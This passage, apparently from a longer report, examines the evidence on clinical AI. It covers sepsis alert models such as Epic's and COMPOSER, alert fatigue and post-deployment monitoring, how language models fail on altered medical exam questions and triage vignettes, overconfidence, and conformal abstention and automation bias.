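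That is about 87 fewer deaths than the expected 259. If a third of hospital deaths involve sepsis, as they do nationally, only about 86 of those 259 patients would have had it. The alarm would have had to prevent nearly every sepsis death to explain the whole difference, which is implausible. The model may have helped, but something else must have changed too. The later period ran from late August to late December, so it missed most of the winter, and there was no comparison group from the same months.

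*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports more modest and more believable results. The model was less accurate in two emergency departments than its vendor had reported. Still, after staff began receiving alerts that prompted a short team meeting about the child, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, but that difference could be due to chance.

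### How false alarms teach clinicians to ignore right ones

At the rates in the 2021 study, the model flagged about 22 patients a day in Michigan, of whom two or three had sepsis. Roughly every other day, it flagged a patient whose sepsis clinicians had not treated in time. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time, and the chance that any ten alerts in a row were all false was 28% (0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28). Ten false alarms give a nurse good reason to stop checking, just as ten correct suggestions gave radiologists reason to relax in the mammogram experiment.

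The nurse will seldom find out when she is wrong. In the four-system study, the typical correct alert came between two and ten hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and another nurse may have taken over by then. Right and wrong alerts also look the same on the screen, so a habit of dismissing wrong alerts extends to right ones. Alert fatigue therefore leads clinicians to follow less advice, whether right or wrong, which lowers both *w* and *c* in the formula for team accuracy.

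*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a systematic review, quotes a report that nurses ignored most alerts from an early-warning system. This caused the software to repeat the alerts for the same patients, which made alert fatigue worse.

Many hospitals respond by muting alerts for a patient for some hours after the first one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated this muting with scores from the second version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals near Boston. When the researchers counted one result per hospitalization, there were six false alerts for every true one and the AUROC was 0.86. But clinicians see alerts as they arrive, and when the scores were assessed hour by hour, there were 24 false alerts for every true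 one and the AUROC was 0.62. Muting alerts for eight hours reduced that AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one.

Raising the threshold has limits too. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might balance alert fatigue against better decisions. In the Massachusetts test, the second version's positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

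It may be better to change who receives the alerts. Instead of pop-ups, *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes ranked lists of high-risk patients for a team to review. Finding one case of sepsis for every eight patients checked doesn't justify interrupting a doctor who is treating someone else, but a nurse assigned to the task could reasonably do those checks.

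### What local testing and monitoring can detect

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before they use it, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. A silent trial can show how many alerts a threshold would produce, how many would be correct, and for which large groups the model performs poorly. The Boston data came from such a trial, in which the AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

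Silent trials can't show whether clinicians will act on the alerts. They also miscount the patients who most need an alarm. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated does not count as a case. If the model flags that patient, the trial counts the alert as a false alarm.

Monitoring becomes harder once clinicians can see the alerts, because acting on them changes patients' outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would suffer organ failure without treatment. If clinicians act on the alerts and prevent ten of those failures, the records will show that only 10% of the alerts were right, instead of 20%. A hospital relying on those records could abandon an alarm that was helping patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated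 this effect and found that when a model made treatment 16 percentage points more likely, its apparent positive predictive value was about 65% below the true value.

For sepsis, the opposite error is also possible. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders count toward the definition of sepsis, they can make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced.

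Hospitals could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients to get an unbiased measure of the alarm's performance, but this becomes hard to justify once the alarm is part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction instead. It requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and so far it applies only to models that make one prediction per patient, whereas sepsis models update their scores throughout the day. They also show that treatment does not distort the share of unflagged patients who later have the outcome, as long as the model influences clinicians only through its alerts. That measure becomes unreliable if clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

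Monitoring a model's average performance, however closely, reveals little about how it performs on rare kinds of patients. Only one of the 1,397 women admitted through obstetrics in the Massachusetts study had sepsis by the definition used to train the model, and the AUROC for that group was 0.80. Another definition also yielded one case, but an AUROC of 0.04. Doctors can't use either number to judge whether to believe the next pregnant patient's score. COMPOSER, another sepsis model, addresses this problem by not scoring patients who differ too much from its training data.

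## Language models on altered and unusual medical cases

The developers of a sepsis model can measure how far a new patient's numbers lie from their training records, but that comparison is hard to make for an LLM. Its training text includes much of the published medical literature, so almost every disease, drug and symptom appears in it. Even a very odd case consists of familiar words, though their combination or the reasoning the case requires may be new. For example, a common complaint with one detail that makes the usual answer wrong may have no counterpart in the text.

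Exam scores can't show how well a model handles altered or unusual cases, partly because the questions are public and may have been in its training data. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave models only the answer choices to an exam question and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for about one question in four. They may have memorized the question or inferred it from distinctive choices. But memorization can't explain most of each model's score, since every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct.

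Researchers therefore take familiar material and change it so that the remembered pattern gives the wrong answer.

### Taking away the right option

Here is an invented exam question. A healthy three-day-old girl, born at term, has had blotchy red patches with small pale bumps since yesterday. She is feeding well, her temperature is 36.9°C and the rest of the examination is normal. What is the best next step?

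- A. Reassure the parents
- B. Start an intravenous antiviral drug
- C. Take a skin biopsy
- D. Prescribe a steroid cream

The answer is A, because this is a common and harmless newborn rash. In the altered version, option A reads "None of the other answers" and everything else stays the same. A is still correct, since the baby needs none of the other three options. A doctor who knows the rash is harmless can choose A by rejecting B, C and D, but a model that has only learned to associate this description with the word "reassure" can no longer use that word to find the answer.

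Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set based on the US medical licensing exam. A clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them, and six models answered both versions of those 68. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 81% to 43%. GPT-4o (the model used in Lahore and Nairobi), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost 26 to 37 percentage points. Accuracy fell less for the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini dropped from 96% to 79%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84%.

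Even a model that reasoned through the questions might have scored lower on the altered version, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it would have scored the same on both. Exam writers often ask for the best of several defensible options, and once the best is removed, the second best can look good enough. This is probably why the clinician rejected so many of the altered questions. No doctors took the test, and they might have lost some points too. But difficulty with the format can't easily explain why one model lost 38 points and another lost nine.

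### Cases built to trap habit

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors as well as language models. The researchers wrote 100 new questions around the *Einstellung* effect, a psychological term for fixation on a familiar method that blocks a better one. Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Others make a familiar treatment tempting when the right choice is to get more information first. A third group puts a laboratory value near the usual cut-off for treatment, in a context that makes the cut-off irrelevant.

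One question describes a patient who has no brain and takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests a bleed in the brain. GPT-4o still considered a brain bleed possible. Another question describes a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. Several models trained specifically on medical text still scored close to zero because their answers did not stay on topic.

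The physicians fell into some of the traps as well. On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right 51% of the time on those 20, almost the same as its overall score, so its mistakes seem to have been largely unrelated to the doctors' mistakes. (With only 20 questions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 70%.) If the errors are independent and exactly one of the two is right, the probability that it is the AI is

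(0.52 × 0.34) / (0.52 × 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.48) ≈ 0.36.

The same calculation gave 0.79 in the earlier example, where the AI was the more accurate of the two. A physician who sensibly defers to the model on ordinary questions should therefore keep her own answer on questions like these, if she can tell the two kinds apart.

### An audit that keeps trying

Both sets of questions are fixed, so developers can train on them once they are public. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, automated the alteration of questions so that each test has new ones. They gave 16 models MedQA questions, kept 100 that each model had answered correctly, and had an AI agent alter them in six ways. The table shows each alteration applied to the newborn question.

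| Alteration | Change to the question | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Removed answer | An option stating that none is correct replaces reassurance | The new option |
| Inverted question | It asks which options are *not* the best next step | B, C and D together |
| More options | Four or five plausible choices join the list, such as a night in hospital | Reassurance |
| Distraction | The text mentions that the family's dog has arthritis | Reassurance |
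| Misleading cue | A colleague recently saw a similar rash that turned out to be herpes | Reassurance |
| Impossible finding | Her temperature becomes 48°C, and a new option states that the text contains false information | The new option |

If the model still answered correctly, the agent tried another alteration or combined several, for up to five rounds. Typically, 94% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions.

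The 94% figure counts a single error in up to five attempts as a failure, so it is higher than the chance that a model will fail on one altered question. Inverting the question caused an error about 60% of the time on average, and three independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one error on 94% of questions (1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94). The scoring was also strict. A model that named only B and C as "not the best next step" got no credit, although it had understood the case. Physicians who checked samples of the altered questions found flaws in 14% of those with added options, but in only 3% or 4% of those with inverted questions or impossible findings.

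The second half of the audit avoids the problem of repeated attempts by rewriting each case only once. It used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The agent picked a criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the case with a distraction, a misleading cue or an impossible finding. The six best models then missed the criterion 76% of the time on average. Some of these misses may be ordinary variation, since any rewording can change what a long answer includes, but that is unlikely to explain all of them at a rate this high.

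It is less clear how much the misleading cues contributed. In their results section, Pan and colleagues describe the cues as highly effective on exam questions, but in their discussion they describe them as ineffective there.

### How far altered questions resemble patients

Clinics have no equivalent of an agent that searches for a model's weak points, and Kim and colleagues concede that doctors are unlikely to meet their questions in practice. But some of the alterations resemble everyday problems. A typing error can produce an impossible temperature, a long record contains many irrelevant facts, and a referral letter may strongly suggest the wrong diagnosis. Nobody knows what share of real patients' cases would make a model fail in these ways, so the failure rates can't be converted into a rate of harm.

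The Kenyan trial shows that such a conversion could mislead. GPT-4o's score fell by at least 26 points when the correct answer was "none of the other answers", but outside physicians judged about 92% of its red alerts at Penda's clinics to be sound. Most of Penda's patients had common illnesses, for which the familiar answer is usually right. The altered questions are more informative about the few patients for whom that answer is wrong.

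The other objection is that the models are old. Kim and colleagues tested models available in December 2024 or shortly after, and the 2026 audit included none newer than mid-2025. Models have clearly improved since then on unaltered questions. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.8% on MedQA, 4.8 points more than GPT-4o, and improved by about 26% on the reasoning questions in a harder set, MedXpertQA.

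Newer models still depend on the answer choices. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 12 models in September 2026 on 2,576 exam questions, with and without the choices, and average accuracy fell from 82% to 51% without them. The best model without choices was GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026. Judging from its costs and scores, its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 66%. Accuracy fell the most for the two models with specialist medical training, by 38 and 40 points. Doctors would also find the questions harder without choices, and some questions would then have several reasonable answers. But a clinician who types a question into a chatbot rarely supplies four options, so the lower score better indicates the accuracy she can expect.

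A test similar to the "none of the other answers" test also suggests that the weakness persists. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct choice from 500 MedQA questions and gave them to five leading models. The models still picked a wrong option in 55% to 81% of responses, depending on the model. The rates were similar, 53% to 82%, on 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a set written for African medicine.

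### ChatGPT Health and the clinical extremes

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that advises the public on symptoms and on how soon to see a doctor. It serves patients rather than clinicians, so it is not a co-pilot, and no clinician checks its answers before patients act on them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested the service on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

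For the cases with a single correct level, the results were as follows.

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be under-represented in the training data. Their own results count against a simple version of that explanation. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. These are extreme emergencies, but the test used textbook presentations of them.

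The 52% comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In the version with measurements, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised, a sign that he was tiring. The service's response mentioned the danger but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The service had learned the usual signs of a severe attack, which he did not yet show even though he was heading towards one.

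Irrelevant or misleading details affected this product too. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13% of responses when relatives played down the symptoms and in 3% when they did not, though nearly all of the advice stayed within acceptable limits. All 16 responses to a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills included a crisis-line banner, but none did when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide.

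### Which failures have shrunk

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompt, then a version in a patient's own words. The table shows how often the models advised going to the emergency department immediately for each emergency. It gives both counts where two AI judges interpreted the free-text answers differently.

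| Emergency | ChatGPT Health | Six models, original prompt | Patient's words, one-letter answer | Patient's words, free-text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

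With the original prompt, the six models missed 17% of the emergencies. The fall from 52% overstates the progress, because the six models received only the basic version of each vignette, without the added details about relatives or access to care. On that version, ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergencies. The clearest gain is on asthma with measurements, which all the newer models recognized whenever they had to answer with a letter.

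The free-text results are less alarming than they look, because every answer scored as a miss still told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. Many gave a conditional plan, such as checking blood sugar now and going to the emergency department if it is high. The physician who audited a sample of these answers considered most of them safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. That view is reasonable for the version of the case with symptoms only, but harder to accept for the one with raised carbon dioxide.

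Later models still miss some emergencies. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions, 50 of which described emergencies (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough on 8% of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 16% and Grok 4.1 on 22%. Respiratory physicians marked these free-text answers, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 52% or the 17%.

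Psychiatry is a useful comparison because its emergencies often lack an abnormal test result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time advising care within 24–48 hours. In these cases, they often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly but did not treat the case as an emergency because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. ChatGPT Health had made the same kind of mistake with asthma. The low miss rate partly reflects caution, since 97% of all the chatbots' errors overstated the urgency. Newer models were not consistently better. In four pairs of older and newer models from the same family, the share of emergencies recognized rose in two, fell in one and stayed the same in one.

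The evidence suggests that language models have improved on emergencies where measurements indicate the danger, but less on cases where the usual warning sign is missing or none of the offered answers fits. GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest model tested in these studies, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

A model that fails on unusual cases would be much safer if it also sounded less sure about them. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked each chatbot to rate its confidence, the chatbots rated it high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 missed emergencies. They chose the right level of urgency only about 53% of the time, so a user could not have relied on the ratings to spot errors.

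Asking a model how sure it is may be the wrong way to measure its confidence. Kim and colleagues instead put each trap question to the models 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. They compared confidence with accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right half the time scores 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. If it were 50% confident in every answer, it would score 0.25. Even the best models were overconfident on the trap questions, and smaller models were worse. For a clinician, getting the same answer when asking a chatbot the same question again is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

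One explanation lies in how developers train and test the models. Kalai and colleagues, whose 2025 argument *No One Size Fits All* (2026) summarizes, hold that the usual methods reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of success is worth making. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a model with probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering only when

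**p > k / (1 + k).**

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Developers could train a model with such a penalty so that it learns to abstain when it is less certain. But the model has to estimate its probability of being right, and training on ordinary questions may not teach it to recognize the unusual ones on which its estimate is too high.

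Developers can also instruct a finished model to be careful, which takes less work. Handler and colleagues found that on 30% of 861 HealthBench questions, and on 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to elicit such errors, models gave an inappropriate answer when they should have asked a question, abstained or referred the person on. Safety instructions reduced the problem in every model but did not eliminate it. Instructions can also affect accuracy. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed care, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% on the triage vignettes in a single run, compared with 74% for the same patient messages without the instruction.

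Language models' answers can include requests for missing facts when the format allows it. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' free-text test, 37% of answers included at least one question for the patient, and 60% gave advice that depended on information missing from the prompt. The ChatGPT Health test prevented this by instructing the service to choose a level even if it would normally request more information. Some clinical tools impose a similar limit. AI Consult, for example, has no colour for cases where the model has too little information to judge.

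## A sepsis model that declines to predict on unfamiliar patients

Unlike AI Consult, COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), withholds its risk score and marks a case "indeterminate" when the patient's data differ too much from its training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* and tested it on records from UCSD and Emory University Hospital. They wanted to reduce false alarms and to prevent a near-empty record from producing a low score that staff would take as an all-clear.

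### From a patient's record to 40 numbers

Every hour, COMPOSER takes in 34 vital signs and laboratory results, such as pulse, temperature and lactate, and six background facts, such as age and sex. If no new result has arrived, the software reuses the last one and fills any remaining gaps with an average value.

A two-day-old blood test is a weaker guide to a patient's condition than a fresh one, so COMPOSER shrinks old values towards the average. It multiplies each value's distance from the average by a weight,

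**weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24))),**

where *δ* is the number of hours since the measurement and *α* is a number that the model learns for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. If *α* is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days. The model therefore knows something about the age of each result, but it can't directly use the frequency of testing as a clue to doctors' suspicions, as the first Epic Sepsis Model used their orders.

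A small neural network (a program that learns useful combinations of its inputs) then condenses everything into a summary of 40 numbers. Another network turns that summary into a risk score between 0 and 1, but only if the summary passes a familiarity test.

### Conformal prediction

The test uses conformal prediction, a method that judges a new case by its rank among known cases. Suppose a doctor ranks 99 past patients and one new patient by how unusual each looks compared with the rest. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, she is equally likely to hold any rank, so she has a 5% chance of being among the five most unusual. If she is among them, the doctor has some reason to think she comes from a different population. As *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) explains, the method assumes only exchangeability,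 which means that any of the 100 patients could equally well have been the new one.

COMPOSER stores two sets of summaries from its training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. It measures how alike two summaries are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. The oddness of a summary, *η*, is minus the sum of its similarities to all the others in the set, with the new patient's summary included in the set. A higher *η* means an odder patient. For a set of *M* stored examples,

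**p = (number of stored examples whose η is at least as high as the new patient's) / M.**

COMPOSER calculates *p* separately for each set and scores the patient if either value is above 0.05. In the two invented cases below, each set holds 100 stored examples.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| *η* among the septic examples | −21 | −15 |
| Septic examples at least as odd | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
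| *p* for the septic set | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| *η* among the non-septic examples | −64 | −18 |
| Non-septic examples at least as odd | 31 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| *p* for the non-septic set | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Result | Scored | Indeterminate |

Patient A would be a very unusual case of sepsis, but she resembles patients without sepsis, so COMPOSER gives her a score. Patient B resembles neither group, so COMPOSER declines to make a prediction.

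A patient who fits both sets is borderline and gets a middling score. Standard conformal prediction lists every label that fits, so it would give this patient both labels and Patient B none. COMPOSER abstains only when no label fits, so "indeterminate" means that the patient is unfamiliar.

Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples partly because they had few missing values and partly because the model could classify them easily. With random samples of past patients, the test would reject only about 5% of new patients from the same population. The actual test is stricter, and it can reject a patient from the training hospital simply because her record is sparse.

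### The 2021 validation

The study covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments. COMPOSER rejected roughly 20% of the hourly windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. It rejected windows more often in intensive care, including about a quarter of the non-septic ones. Only about 1% of septic patients had every septic window rejected, which left them no chance of an alarm.

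Emory supplied none of the training data. There, the researchers compared COMPOSER with a plain neural network that used the same number of inputs.

| | Intensive care: plain network | Intensive care: COMPOSER | Emergency: plain network | Emergency: COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| Specificity | 67.0% | 90.7% | 82.1% | 94.7% |
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
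| Alerts that were right | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

The model raised about 85% fewer false alarms in intensive care and 78% fewer in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, that would mean about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the others. About 3% of the windows in Emory's intensive care units were septic. At a specificity of 67%, a model that caught every one of them would be right in about 9% of its alerts (0.03 / (0.03 + 0.33 × 0.97) ≈ 0.09), yet the study reports 23% for the plain network. The researchers must have counted some of these measures differently from others, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

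COMPOSER's developers credit the reduction in false alarms to the "indeterminate" label, but the plain network they compared it with also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old results. In intensive care, the share of non-septic windows with a false alarm fell by almost 24 percentage points. Abstention seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, because COMPOSER rejected only about 25% of those windows, and nearly all of them would otherwise have had to cause false alarms. A cleaner test would compare COMPOSER with the same model without the familiarity check.

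The study also compared COMPOSER with the Epic model at UCSD. COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms in intensive care, but in the emergency department the false alarm rates were almost the same, 0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour.

### Deaths from sepsis after the launch

UCSD began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. The nurse could answer that they suspected no infection, that treatment was under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it.

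After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model of the earlier months, adjusted for season, age, other illnesses and Covid, predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference amounts to about 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

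Less than half of that gap in mortality is an observed fall: the death rate dropped by 0.8 percentage points from 10.3% before the launch. The other 1.1 points are a rise that the statistical model predicted but that didn't happen. It was reasonable to expect some rise because the five months were mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse.

The figures also imply that about 0.75 patients with sepsis died per day both before and after the launch, while the number counted as having sepsis rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 per day. As with the Epic model, alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that made patients count as septic. If the extra patients had milder infections, the death rate would fall even if no lives were saved. Winter infections could also explain the extra cases. The typical severity of illness was the same in both periods, which counts against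 milder cases having lowered the death rate by much.

Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that serves more disadvantaged patients. Both departments used the model, so the study had no comparison group from the same months. UC San Diego announced that the algorithm "resulted in" a 17% reduction in mortality, but Boussina and colleagues claim only an association.

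Even if the launch did save lives, this evidence can't show that abstention was the reason. Nurses received training before the launch and frequent feedback after it. Physicians had reviewed silent alerts in advance, and the team had adjusted the algorithm in response. Neither department tried a version without the familiarity check. Abstaining also never identifies a septic patient, so it could save lives only indirectly, if having fewer false alerts led nurses to take the remaining ones more seriously. Nurses did respond to about 94% of alerts, but each saw fewer than two a month, too few to cause alert fatigue, whatever kept the number low. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, concludes more generally that the benefit of sepsis models depends on who receives the alerts and what they do next.

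### Rare diseases behind ordinary numbers

COMPOSER's check is well suited to catching data that look odd, such as a mistyped result, a missing set of blood tests or a combination of values that no stored example resembles. It is much less useful when an unusual disease produces ordinary values. In an adrenal crisis, a sudden shortage of the hormone cortisol, a patient can have a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. Those values fit the septic examples, so COMPOSER would probably accept the case and give the patient a high score. Pregnancy raises the pulse and the white cell count, but often not beyond the range seen in other patients. The 2021 version also had no input for pregnancy, so a pregnant woman could easily pass the check even if the training data had included no one like her.

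The check may also miss some oddities because the network that produces the summary can discard details that didn't help predict sepsis in the training data, even if they matter for this patient. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so a summary with the same proportions as a typical one but ten times as large would count as equally familiar.

The check may be more useful for noticing that a whole population has changed. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate results and reviewing the model if that share rises, which a hospital can do without knowing who turned out to have sepsis. In a kidney-disease example from *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a standard conformal method was supposed to include the right answer for 90% of patients. It did so for 97% in one dataset but only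 22–25% in another. So large a shortfall is a clear warning, but a hospital would see it only after confirming the diagnoses.

The same example shows why the guarantees of conformal prediction are weakest where clinicians most need them. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that these guarantees fail if the images or the mix of diseases changes. COMPOSER partly avoids the problem with disease mix because it tests the septic and non-septic sets separately, so a change in how common sepsis is would not affect *p*, though a change in the other illnesses on the ward still could. Hospitals could restore the guarantee by recalibrating on fresh cases, but *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that doing this often enough is not feasible in clinical practice.

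### What clinicians do when the AI abstains

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. They propose sorting indeterminate cases by risk and by how much data is missing, so that a sparse record could prompt a recommendation for more blood tests. In UCSD's emergency departments, nurses got an alert only when a score passed the threshold, so an indeterminate result presumably looked the same to them as a low one.

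Telling clinicians about an abstention has its own risks. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 US clinicians vignettes of real patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own treatment. Each clinician judged three patients without AI and six with it. Half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the others, the software replaced every wrong prediction with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

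| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the unneeded treatments that the AI had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took it as a "no" anyway, or that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that familiarity may help, although the experienced group also included more physicians.

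*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". This slightly overstates the result, since accuracy was five points higher than when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. But the abstentions were unrealistically good, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The software therefore withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones, whereas a real system would let some errors through.

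The result may not fully apply to COMPOSER, which makes one prediction per patient and so never shows some answers while hiding others. If it does apply, the error would be serious, because a nurse who reads "indeterminate" as "no sepsis" may delay antibiotics.

### A language model for borderline scores

UCSD has since added an LLM for patients whose scores are close to the alarm threshold. In Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, a score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, Mixtral, an open LLM, processes the clinical notes and imaging reports and answers yes-or-no questions about signs such as confusion or fluid in the lungs. The software runs each question three times and takes the majority answer. A calculator then uses Bayes' rule to rank sepsis against 18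 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and pancreatitis. The alert appears if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has found signs of a suspected bacterial infection.

In past records, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases caught stayed at about 72%. Results were similar when the system ran silently on new patients. When asked directly whether a patient had sepsis, the LLM caught only 34% of cases, so the benefit came from using it to find facts in the notes and leaving the diagnosis to the calculator.

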